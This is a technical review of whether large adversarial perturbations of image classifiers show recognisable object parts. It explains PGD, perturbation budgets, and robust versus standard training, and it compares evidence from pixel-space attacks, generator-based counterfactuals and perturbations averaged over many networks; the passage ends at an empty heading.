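# What Large Adversarial Perturbations of Image Classifiers Look Like, and Whether They Show Object Parts

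## Perturbation size, visibility and what would count as an ear or a tail

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "school bus". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, computed to alter that label. Interest in such changes grew out of a surprising finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) that a network misclassified altered images that were indistinguishable from ordinary ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", and most research since then has kept the change too small to see.

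A smaller body of work studies perturbations large enough to see. If someone alters a photograph until a network labels it "cat", the alteration might contain ears and whiskers, or it might be coloured noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason not to expect ears. It remarks that, to a classifier, "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural than any other feature that predicts the label equally well. Training rewards correct answers, so a classifier can use any pattern that produces them, whether or not people can see it. An ear in a perturbation therefore needs explaining, and a perturbation without one may still exploit a feature that predicts the label very well.

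### Pixels, gradients and projected gradient descent

A digital colour image is an array of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32×32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values. Networks for ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, commonly take images of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values. We write x for the image, d for the number of values in it, and δ for the perturbation, which is an array of the same shape as x. The perturbed image is x + δ.

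The classifier gives x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function L(x, y) turns the scores into a single number that is small when class y gets a high probability. The input gradient is a list of d slopes, one for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses slopes with respect to the network's weights to adjust those weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

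An untargeted perturbation raises the loss for the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success, while a targeted one lowers the loss for a single wrong class chosen in advance. For example, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) minimised the negative log probability that their networks gave to the target class.

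The usual way to compute either kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, usually with a small random perturbation inside the budget ε.
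2. Compute the input gradient at the current, already perturbed image.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its slope, so that the loss for the true class rises (untargeted) or the loss for the target class falls (targeted).
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from its original, and keep all values in the valid range.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

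One untargeted round is δ ← Π(δ + α · sign ∇L(x + δ, y)), where Π is the return to the budget in step 4. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8 levels. Without Π, those steps could change a value by 14 levels, which would exceed the budget.

This version limits the change to each value separately. When the limit applies to the perturbation's overall length instead, the usual step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed size, and step 4 shrinks the whole perturbation. The difference is visible in the pictures because a sign step changes every value by the same amount, even in sky and grass, while a scaled step puts most of the change where the gradient is largest.

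### What a budget looks like

Two norms measure the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, √(Σδᵢ²), which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels out of 255, about 3% of its range.

An ℓ2 budget is hard to interpret without the image size, because the same budget allows larger changes to each value in a smaller image. If a perturbation spreads its budget ε evenly over d values, each one changes by ε/√d, because the squares of d such changes add up to ε². With ε = 1 on a 224×224×3 image, each value changes by 1/388, or about 0.0026. This is roughly two thirds of a level, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same ε changes each value by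 0.018, or between four and five levels.

The change also need not be spread evenly over the image. An ℓ2 budget of 40 on a 224×224×3 image amounts to about 26 levels per value if it is spread out, but if it is concentrated in one place, it is enough to turn a black square of 23×23 pixels white. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two perturbations of ImageNet photographs with the same ℓ2 norm, one imperceptible and the other changing what the picture shows. Covering up a small object uses little of the budget. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't determine visibility either. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), the threshold of visibility, judged by eye, was about 15 levels for perturbations that covered the image evenly and about 100 for uneven ones from an optimiser called BFGS.

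*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a larger survey on evenly spread perturbations, in which 330 people each looked at 50 bird photographs of 224×224 pixels and said whether someone had tampered with them. Most judgements were right at an ℓ∞ of 4/255 or more, and over 80% were right at 8/255. The participants had just seen a sample at 8/255 and knew what to look for, so casual viewers would presumably notice less. Still, 8/255 is a very common budget in papers that call their changes imperceptible. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports that people given up to ten seconds to decide whether two images were identical detected weaker perturbations 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

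On tiny images, a perturbation of 8/255 can leave a visible grain and sometimes also change what the picture appears to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked a small group of people about CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at that budget, and estimated that about 10% of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

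An adversarial perturbation can be visible. Elsayed and colleagues call the contrary view a common misunderstanding. An example is adversarial because someone designed it to cause a mistake. If it also had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one for people, because altering what a person sees is by definition perceptible. Their test on human observers used perturbations with an ℓ∞ of 32/255, which were noticeable on the screen but, in their judgement, too small to change the object for a viewer with unlimited time. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which focuses on security, reaches a compatible view. Its search for real attacks found no compelling case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original.

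When a perturbation is large, it can be unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, which is reasonable while the change is modest. But once the change has turned a dog into something that people would also call a cat, the answer "cat" is hardly an error. The term "large-budget perturbation" means only that the budget was big enough for the change to be plainly visible, whether or not the classifier's answer counts as a mistake.

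### Enlarging a faint pattern or computing a new one

Published pictures of perturbations are made in two ways that are easy to confuse. A researcher can compute a perturbation under a tiny budget and multiply it by 50 for display. This only raises the contrast, so the pattern is still the one PGD found right next to the original image. Or the researcher can run PGD again with a budget 50 times as large. Later rounds then compute the gradient in step 2 from an image that earlier rounds have already changed a good deal. If an early round happens to leave a faint ear-like edge, later rounds can sharpen it, which multiplication cannot do.

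Mądry and colleagues found that larger perturbations correlate less with the gradient at the original image, and that some point partly against it.

The famous perturbation that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon is very small. Elsayed and colleagues write that, when magnified until it is perceptible, it has no structure that people find meaningful. This does not show what the same network would produce under a large perturbation budget. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) includes both magnified and large-budget pictures. Some show input gradients, clipped and rescaled to make them visible. Others show the results of rerunning PGD with much larger budgets than those used in training. The table compares the training and picture budgets for CIFAR-10 and for a subset of ImageNet in which animal classes were merged into broad groups such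 as dog, bird and crab. The last column converts the picture budgets into levels out of 255, assuming that ℓ2 perturbations are spread evenly and that ImageNet images are 224×224 pixels.

| Images and norm | Training budget | Picture budget | Change per value in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 | at most 32 levels |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | about 22 levels |
| ImageNet subset, ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | at most 64 levels |
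| ImageNet subset, ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | about 26 levels |

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts a network's weights until the average loss on ordinary labelled images is low. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, uses perturbed images instead. For each training image, PGD searches for the perturbation within a fixed training budget that increases the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. The objective is to minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y) over the weights, where the maximum is taken over all δ within the budget. A classifier trained this way is called adversarially trained, or robust.

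An adversarially trained classifier is robust only to perturbations of limited size. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The standard network labelled 94.1% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.7% after a targeted PGD attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained one labelled 87.8% of clean images correctly and 61.6% under that attack, but only 14.2% at 16/255. Scale helps less than one might hope. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached 74% at 8/255 under a somewhat stronger set of attacks. Large perturbations can fool both kinds of classifier, so we can compare the perturbations that fool each.

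### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define the features a classifier can learn. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the picture looks, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label, that is, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ, that is, if E[min_{δ∈Δ} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust, so it helps predict the class on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label using perturbations in Δ.

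A toy model from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates the distinction. One strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features has random noise of standard deviation 1 and a mean only 0.03 from zero, in the direction of the correct label. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of that mean, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of the weak features becomes 0.03 in the wrong direction and the classifier's accuracy drops below 1%, but the strong feature hardly changes. Standard training makes a classifier rely on the weak features, whereas adversarial training makes it rely on the strong one.

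A feature is "robust" in this sense only relative to a budget. An ear that survives every change of 8/255 will not survive a budget large enough to paint over it. The definition also doesn't depend on whether people can recognise the feature. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, and they support their account with an experiment on relabelled images, but incomprehensibility is a claim about the features found in real data, not part of the definition. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, raise the possibility that some non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a perturbation could exploit a non-robust feature and still involve a nameable part.

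Some perturbations may not involve any feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues took perturbations that fooled one network and tested them on four others, identical except for their random starting weights. If a perturbation had little effect on the other four, they classed it as an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to the first network. By the loosest of their three thresholds, bugs made up 39.6% of successful perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 network at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The measure assumes that separately trained copies learn much the same features, an assumption Crawford and colleagues expect to fail for some architectures and datasets. If that assumption holds here, larger perturbations are better for finding object parts, because they seldom depend on the quirks of one network.

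### Parts, and three questions about them

A semantic part is a piece of an object that people can name, such as an ear, a tail or a crest. It has a shape and a place on the body, and much of what perturbations contain has neither. Texture covers a surface, so a patch of fur may suggest a dog without showing any piece of one. Colour can change everywhere at once, as in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), where large, obvious colour shifts fool a network while the object stays what it was. Outlines are harder to judge. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports recognisable contours in averaged perturbations, but a contour that follows a whole head can include an ear even if the ear has no special role. Elsayed and colleagues looked informally at their own perturbations and noted disrupted edges, strengthened edges, altered texture and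 use of the image's dark regions, but did not list ears or tails.

A perturbation can also fall on a body part without changing its shape. In *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021), most of the change falls on key components of the animals and alters their texture, colouring and brightness, though in a few images a bird's beak grows longer or thicker. Reshaping a beak is a much stronger result than brightening an existing ear, but a weaker one than drawing an ear on an animal or aeroplane that had none.

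Even with "part" pinned down, asking whether a perturbation shows an ear runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

A captioned picture in a paper can show little more than whether the pattern resembles an ear to someone who knows the target class. A viewer who has read that the target was "dog" has a reason to call two pointed blobs ears. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that attacks on robust networks leave visible artefacts. An artefact need not look like anything, so visibility alone is not evidence of an ear.

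Testing whether people can name the part without knowing the target requires an experiment with uncaptioned images and a control, such as the same perturbation turned upside down. Asking participants to choose between "cat" and "dog" is not enough, because they may choose correctly from the texture of the fur without seeing an ear.

An ear-shaped region of a perturbation may contribute almost nothing to the classifier's output. The perturbation of a 224×224 image has 150,528 values, and the target score could depend on speckle in the background even if every viewer sees the ear. Testing the region's effect requires adding only that region to the clean image, or deleting it from the perturbation, and comparing the change in the target score with the change caused by a region of equal size and strength elsewhere.

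## Large perturbations of standard and adversarially trained classifiers compared by eye

Much later work starts from a comparison by Tsipras and colleagues, who used test images from MNIST (28×28 greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet (their name for the ImageNet subset with merged animal classes). For each dataset, they trained one standard network and two robust ones, one against ℓ∞ perturbations and the other against ℓ2. They then ran untargeted PGD on all three networks with the same large budget and looked at the resulting images.

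Using the same budget for both kinds of network matters because much smaller perturbations can fool a standard one. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.314 cut the standard network's accuracy from 92% to 9%, while the network trained against that budget still classified 69% of images correctly. If PGD had stopped at the first wrong answer, the standard network's images would have looked unchanged because the perturbations were tiny. PGD instead kept searching for the highest-loss image within the budget, so the perturbations could be equally large for both kinds of network.

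The perturbation budgets used to make the pictures were much larger than those used to train the robust networks, about 8 to 50 times as large on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, depending on the images and the norm. Tsipras and colleagues say that training against such budgets would be impossible, since changes that large can alter the true class of the image.

The standard networks' images looked like noisy versions of the originals. The robust networks' images had "salient characteristics" of another class, and the researchers judged that people could often mistake them for examples of that class. PGD had no target class, so the other class was whichever one resulted from increasing the loss.

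The input gradients of the unperturbed images differed in much the same way. They followed the object's edges for robust networks and looked like noise for standard ones. Some of the structure is therefore already present at the first PGD step. Tsipras and colleagues connect the difference to the strong and weak features of their toy model.

The MNIST pictures are a partial exception because only the ℓ2 perturbations exceeded the training budget, at 4 against 1.5. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for both the pictures and training. At that size the robust network still labelled 90% of the perturbed test digits correctly, so most ℓ∞ perturbations would not have changed its answer. The ℓ∞ pictures are therefore poor evidence about what happens beyond the training budget.

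Methods other than adversarial training can also produce pictures like these. Tsipras and colleagues cite Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), who penalised large input gradients during training and found that targeted perturbations of digits and letters came to resemble the target class. Averaging many perturbations can also bring out recognisable shapes from standard networks, so a single perturbation that looks like noise does not show that the network's perturbations lack such shapes.

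### Fading from one class into another

Tsipras and colleagues also made sequences that fade from the original image x to the perturbed one. Each frame is x + tδ, where δ is the perturbation and t rises from 0 to 1. They describe the result as a smooth, "perceptually plausible" change of class, of a kind that previously required generative models or hand-designed methods. One such model is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They conjecture that their sequences resemble those from GANs because GANs and adversarial training both involve a min-max problem, but they leave this for future work.

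Every frame contains the same pattern δ at a different contrast, so the sequence is as smooth as a cross-fade between any two photographs, and smoothness alone is not impressive. A cross-fade usually looks wrong because of ghosting, where the halfway frame shows two transparent objects on top of each other. PGD starts from the original image and may keep much of its layout, which would let the new features line up with the old ones.

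The sequences also don't show the intermediate images that PGD produced. PGD need not move in a straight line, so a frame halfway along the fade may differ from all of them. Finding out when a stripe or an ear first appears would require those images, or separate runs with increasingly large perturbation budgets.

### Aiming for a chosen class

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used targeted PGD, which changes an image towards a class chosen in advance, on ResNet-50 image classifiers they had trained against ℓ2 perturbations. The photographs came to resemble the target class, and they used the same procedure to generate, repair and edit pictures. The table lists some of their ℓ2 settings. The last column converts the picture budget into levels out of 255, assuming that the change is spread evenly across the image and that images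 are 224×224 pixels, except for CIFAR-10.

| Task | Training budget | Picture budget | Steps × step length | Change per value at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to chosen class, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 300 | 500 × 1 | 197 levels |
| Horse to zebra, apple to orange, summer to winter | 5 | 60 | 80 × 0.5 | 39 levels |
| New image from a random seed, ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 60 × 1 | 26 levels |
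| New image from a random seed, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 × 0.5 | 138 levels |

A budget of 300 barely limits the perturbation. Turning a photograph of this size uniformly mid-grey moves each value by at most half its range, which gives a total distance of at most 0.5 × 388 = 194. PGD can therefore erase the original picture completely without using the whole budget. The budget also has no effect in the horse and zebra runs, because eighty steps of length 0.5 cover a distance of at most 40 and the budget is 60. The number of steps kept those pictures close to the originals, which a caption that gave only ε would not show.

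The starting image also accounts for some of what people see in the final image. To generate a picture of a given class, Santurkar and colleagues drew a random seed from a normal distribution fitted to that class's images, then used PGD to raise the class score. The seed already had typical colours and a rough layout. They also turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into realistic-looking images, but the outlines, including any ears and legs, came from the sketches.

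Their experiment on damaged photographs gives better evidence about parts. They replaced a random 60×60 patch with the image's average colour and ran PGD towards the correct class, with a penalty for changes outside the patch, so that the gradient determined what filled it. They judged the repaired pictures remarkably similar in content to the originals, though some repairs were plausible but different and others were clearly wrong. If an eye reappeared where one had been removed, that would be good evidence of a part in its proper place. But they did not count such cases, and the intact surroundings make it easier to accept a vague patch as an eye.

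Santurkar and colleagues also scored their generated images automatically. On ImageNet the images had an Inception Score of 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. This score is high when a separate, pretrained classifier gives the images confident and varied labels. The images did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score is high because their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often mislead other networks too. A second classifier's confidence therefore can't replace a human viewer's judgment.

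### Matching a particular photograph

A viewer has a lot of freedom in judging whether an image matches a class name, because dogs, for example, look very different from one another. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used PGD to match a specific photograph instead. They started from a source photograph x₁ and searched for the perturbation δ that minimises ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂, where x₂ is the target photograph and R(x) is the representation of an image x, meaning the activations of the last layer before the class scores. They picked both photographs at random from the test set.

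With a standard network, the result often still looked like the source, even though its representation was close to the target's. With a robust network, it looked like the target in its main features, if not in every detail. When the ℓ2 norm of δ was limited, the standard network's representation could approach the target's while the image hardly changed, but the robust network's could not until the limit was far above its training budget. Even under a tight limit, some salient features of the target appeared in the robust network's images.

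With this design, viewers who see a beak in a patch can check whether the target photograph has one. The method also recovered structured random patterns and objects from classes absent from the training data. A robust network's representation evidently keeps much of the visible content, whether or not it belongs to a training class. Recovering an ear therefore shows that the network encodes the ear, but not that it uses the ear to recognise a dog.

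Engstrom and colleagues also interpolated between two representations and searched for an image to match each intermediate point. They report plausible transitions without the ghosting of a pixel-by-pixel fade. This is stronger evidence than such a fade would be, because each frame comes from its own search, which doesn't require the frame to look like a single coherent object.

### Limbs, stripes and blue sky

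Few descriptions of these pictures name an object part. Tsipras and colleagues describe the large-budget images in terms of salient characteristics and resemblance to a class, but don't mention parts such as ears or tails. Santurkar and colleagues list colour, texture and stripes as what changes when a horse becomes a zebra or an apple becomes an orange. These pairs could hardly have shown new parts, because a horse already has nearly every part a zebra has, and summer and winter landscapes have no body parts to exchange. Turning a fish into a dog would be a better test of whether new parts appear.

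Engstrom and colleagues give the clearest mention of a part. They changed the image to increase a single component of R(x), and stopped as soon as it was larger than every other component. Increasing one component added what they call "stripes", and increasing another added "red limbs". These names describe what the researchers saw. They did not test whether the second component responds to limbs specifically or to any long red shape.

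When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse and zebra classifier against ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 perturbations, it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and the translation from zebra to horse failed. They attribute this to the task, because a classifier with only two classes to separate can rely on backgrounds. Blue sky can be a robust feature because it is large, easy to see and hard to remove with a small perturbation. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns, but does not make it rely on the object.

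Tests on altered photographs suggest that robust networks rely on coarse structure more than standard ones do. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, using a one-step method related to PGD. They tested both on stylised images, which replace the original texture but keep the edges and silhouettes. The robust network labelled 11.1% of these correctly, compared with 6.9% for the standard network. On ordinary photographs, the standard network was more accurate, at 75.8% compared with 71.5%. Repeated median filtering, which removes weak edges but keeps strong ones, also reduced the standard network's accuracy more.

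Itazuri and colleagues conclude that robust networks use larger structures, such as silhouettes, and rely less on fine texture. Both networks score very low on the stylised images, so outline alone is not enough for either. The robust network also seems to rely heavily on colour, since its accuracy fell to 23.3% with reversed colours, compared with 32.4% for the standard network. These results are consistent with perturbations that redraw an outline or recolour a large area. A redrawn outline will sometimes include an ear, but the results don't show that the network treats the ear as a separate thing.

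*MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against weak perturbations so that it stays accurate on ordinary images, and reports that the classifier's gradients become more structured as the perturbation budget used in training grows. "Standard" and "robust" are better seen as ends of a range than as separate kinds of network.

### Visual counterfactuals and the choice of norm

A visual counterfactual answers the question of what would have to be different in a picture for the classifier to give another label. Ideally it is the smallest meaningful change that has this effect. The usual formula minimises

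distance(x₀, x) + λ · L(x, y′),

where x₀ is the original image, x the altered one, y′ the new label and λ a weight. This is also a formula for targeted adversarial perturbations. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, note that Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it for explanations in 2017, called adversarial examples "counterfactuals by another name". Whether the result looks like an explanation or like noise then depends on the distance, the classifier and the way the search runs.

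Suppose the target score is a linear function of the pixel values, with slopes g. The best perturbation is then ε · sign(g) under an ℓ∞ budget and ε · g/‖g‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget, as with single PGD steps. If the attacker may instead alter only k separate windows of the image, by at most c per value, the best choice is to add c · sign(g) in the k windows where |g| has the largest total. In this simplified case, the norm determines where the change goes and how strong it is, but the pattern inside each window still comes from g, so if g looks like noise, the change inside the windows does too.

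Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, tried this kind of limit on real networks. A group-sparse attack counts how many patches of the image it touches, instead of how many pixels. Their version, ATOS, slides a 16×16 window across the image two pixels at a time and charges each position

1 − exp(−s/2σ²),

where s is the sum of squared changes inside the window and σ is a constant that shrinks in stages. An untouched window costs nothing. Once σ is small, almost any change costs the full price of 1, so a compact patch is much cheaper than scattered dots. Another term discourages large changes to single values.

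On a standard vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, ATOS changed the label of a bird photograph from "chickadee" to "vacuum". The changes fell partly on the bird, but Heshmati and colleagues say that they were not meaningful to the human eye, as the linear case would suggest. They then attacked two highly ranked robust networks with four group-sparse methods:

- FWnucl, which uses a different kind of group norm, gave noise-like changes.
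- StrAttack gave meaningful changes in some cases, but not for a picture of a slug.
- GSE gave more meaningful changes than StrAttack, but did not always change the label.
- ATOS changed the label every time, and its changes looked to the researchers like features of the new class.

A robust network therefore does not guarantee a recognisable perturbation. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the search method, because the four attacks differ in both. The attacks also had different success rates. On a standard ResNet-152, FWnucl changed the label of only 65.5% of images in the easiest setting and 45.3% in the hardest. Some of its noisy pictures may be failed attacks, which we wouldn't expect to resemble the new class.

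Perturbations that lead to the same label can also look different on two robust networks. In untargeted attacks by Heshmati and colleagues, ATOS reached the label "snail" on both networks, but with different perturbations. A snail-like pattern from one robust network is therefore not enough to show what such patterns look like for robust networks in general.

### When a generator draws the picture

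Many recent counterfactual methods search among the images that a generative model can produce instead of changing pixels directly, which removes most noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and steers those steps with a classifier's gradient. With the same random seed and label, a robust classifier gave better images than a standard one. This comparison isolates the classifier's contribution quite well, but the diffusion model supplies much of the detail and can add an ear, for example, without guidance from the classifier.

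Zaher and colleagues use a different generator, StyleGAN, and measure distance with the internal features of a robust network. In their method a step is short if it changes those features little. To turn a cat into a dog, it works roughly as follows:

1. Find the generator's codes for the cat photograph and for some real dog photograph, and place a series of intermediate codes between them.
2. Adjust the intermediate codes until the path is as short as possible in the robust features.
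3. Release the dog end of the path and adjust the whole path again, now with a term that keeps the last image in the class "dog" according to the classifier under study.
4. From time to time, move the end point back to the nearest image on the path that the classifier already labels "dog", and continue from there.

The last image is the counterfactual. In the animal pictures, the ears, muzzle, fur and facial structure change, while pose, lighting and background stay much the same. Of this group of studies, this one reports changed parts most explicitly, and it used standard classifiers.

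The methods compared all used the same generator but different distances. On animal faces, every method changed the label in 92% to 98% of cases. Zaher and colleagues then used a separate robust network to check whether the results were closer to real images of the target class than to images of other classes. Their method had an average margin of 0.74 in favour of the target class. A method that penalised pixel distance had a margin of −0.48, so its images changed the label but still resembled other classes more, even though the generator could draw dogs.

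Using a robust classifier also helped. Zaher and colleagues ran a plain gradient search through the generator, without their distance, on a standard and a robust classifier. They scored the images with a version of the Fréchet distance based on robust features, where lower is better. The plain search scored 39.7 with the standard classifier and 16.6 with the robust one. Their full method scored 9.4 with a standard classifier.

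None of this shows that the standard classifier uses ears. The path in step 1 ends at a real dog, so the ears are there before the classifier has any influence. The generator can draw them, and the robust features favour changes that people can see. The classifier only has to label the result a dog. The picture may satisfy someone who wants a readable answer to "what would make this a dog?", but it mixes the classifier's evidence with what two other networks have learned. The pixel-space images of Tsipras and colleagues are cruder, but they are cleaner evidence of what a classifier uses, because everything PGD adds comes from the gradient of the network under study.

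### Selected pictures and informed judges

Most of the evidence so far consists of figures that researchers chose and judged themselves. The choosing is a smaller problem than the judging. Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly selected test images throughout their paper, and Engstrom and colleagues included both random photographs and random components of the representation. Tsipras and colleagues say they chose one set of gradient pictures randomly, but don't say this about their large-budget images. Heshmati and colleagues used only two random samples for the robust networks, which is very few for ranking four attacks.

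The judges also knew the answer, a problem that random selection does not fix. An explanation that convinces its makers may not help other people. Fel (2024) found in *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction were good enough to reveal biases in simple cases but were of little use to actual users in complex ones. Heat maps differ from perturbations, but researchers had judged both by eye in much the same way.

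The researchers' expectations are unlikely to explain the main contrast. The same researchers saw another class in the robust networks' images and noise in the standard networks' images. They knew which network had produced each image, which may have exaggerated the difference, but that knowledge alone would probably not make one set look like convincing animals and the other like static. The inversion results support this, because there the viewer compares the result with a given photograph.

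Claims about single parts are much easier to doubt. Most published images show the perturbed picture, x + δ, which can include parts from the original photograph. If PGD turns a cat into a dog, the dog's ears may be the cat's own, slightly reshaped or unchanged. Showing that the perturbation created an ear would require looking at δ by itself or starting from an animal without visible ears. Restricted ImageNet has plenty of those, including fish, crabs and insects, but Tsipras and colleagues did not sort their pictures this way.

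## Averaging small perturbations over many models or many images

A single perturbation of a standard network usually looks like noise, but a pattern too faint to see in one can become visible when researchers combine many. Suppose that network i gives the perturbation Vᵢ = s + nᵢ for some photograph, where s is a pattern common to all the networks and nᵢ is noise that differs from one network to the next. The average over m networks is

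s + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)/m.

If the noise is independent and equally strong in every network, averaging over m networks divides its standard deviation by √m and leaves the pattern s unchanged. With 270 networks, the noise shrinks by a factor of about 16, so a pattern that was a tenth as strong as the noise becomes 1.6 times as strong as the noise that remains.

Averaging can also combine parts of an object that different networks respond to. If a third of the networks respond to a shark's fin and another third to its tail, the average contains both at a third of their strength, while a speckle from a single network fades to 1/270 of its strength. A real feature that only one network uses fades equally.

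### One photograph and 270 networks

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues applied this idea to 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes as different as great white shark, teapot, ambulance and pizza. They downloaded 274 trained networks of many designs and kept four of them back for testing. For each photograph they did the following:

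1. Make ten copies for each of the 270 source networks and add slight random noise to every copy, with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255.
2. Compute an untargeted perturbation for each copy. The main attack was BIM, a close relative of PGD, which took 50 steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02.
3. Average the 2,700 perturbations.
4. For display, multiply the average by −1 and rescale it to the mean and spread of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

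These perturbations are small, so the published pictures show faint patterns with the contrast turned up, not large perturbations. A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but the average over many networks for a photograph of a shark showed the outline of a shark.

Menn and colleagues tested whether other people could see such things. They split the 200 averages into four groups and asked twelve people per group to pick a label for each picture from the list of 20 classes. After they dropped the best and worst score in each group, the remaining scores averaged 80.7%, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

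For lack of resources, they did not show people the single-network perturbations, so the human test has no baseline. They used VGG-16, one of the four test networks, instead. It identified the original class from 56.0% of the averages and 5.5% of the single-network perturbations. With two other gradient-based attacks, CW and DeepFool, it scored 38.0% on the averages and about 5% on the single-network perturbations. People would probably have done poorly on the single-network perturbations too, but they scored 25 points higher than VGG-16 on the averages and might have recognized something that VGG-16 missed.

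People recognised the class of the original photograph, not the wrong class that the networks predicted. An outline alone is enough to tell a shark from a pizza or a broom, and people did not have to name parts such as a fin or a handle. Among the untargeted results, the closest to a separate part comes from CIFAR-10, where the average perturbation for a dog photograph mainly showed the dog's face, while those for a car and a bird showed the whole shape.

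The procedure itself could copy the photograph into the perturbation. Clipping would do so to some extent. If an attack can't push pixel values above 1, it can only darken a white pixel, and multiplying the perturbation by −1 makes that pixel look bright again, as in the photograph. Menn and colleagues therefore left out the clipping. They also repeated the experiment without the added noise and still saw the objects, though less clearly, as expected with a tenth as many perturbations.

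Two attacks that use no gradients gave similar pictures. The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, and the One-pixel attack, in this version, altered three pixels at a time. The Square attack needed about 27,000 perturbations per photograph and the One-pixel attack about 80 hours of computing, so these results cover only 40 and 10 photographs, respectively. Averaging also made the perturbations from different gradient-based attacks more alike. Within the object's outline, their cosine similarity (0 for unrelated patterns, 1 for the same pattern) rose from 0.13–0.31 for single networks to 0.43–0.64.

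### Reversed features and added features

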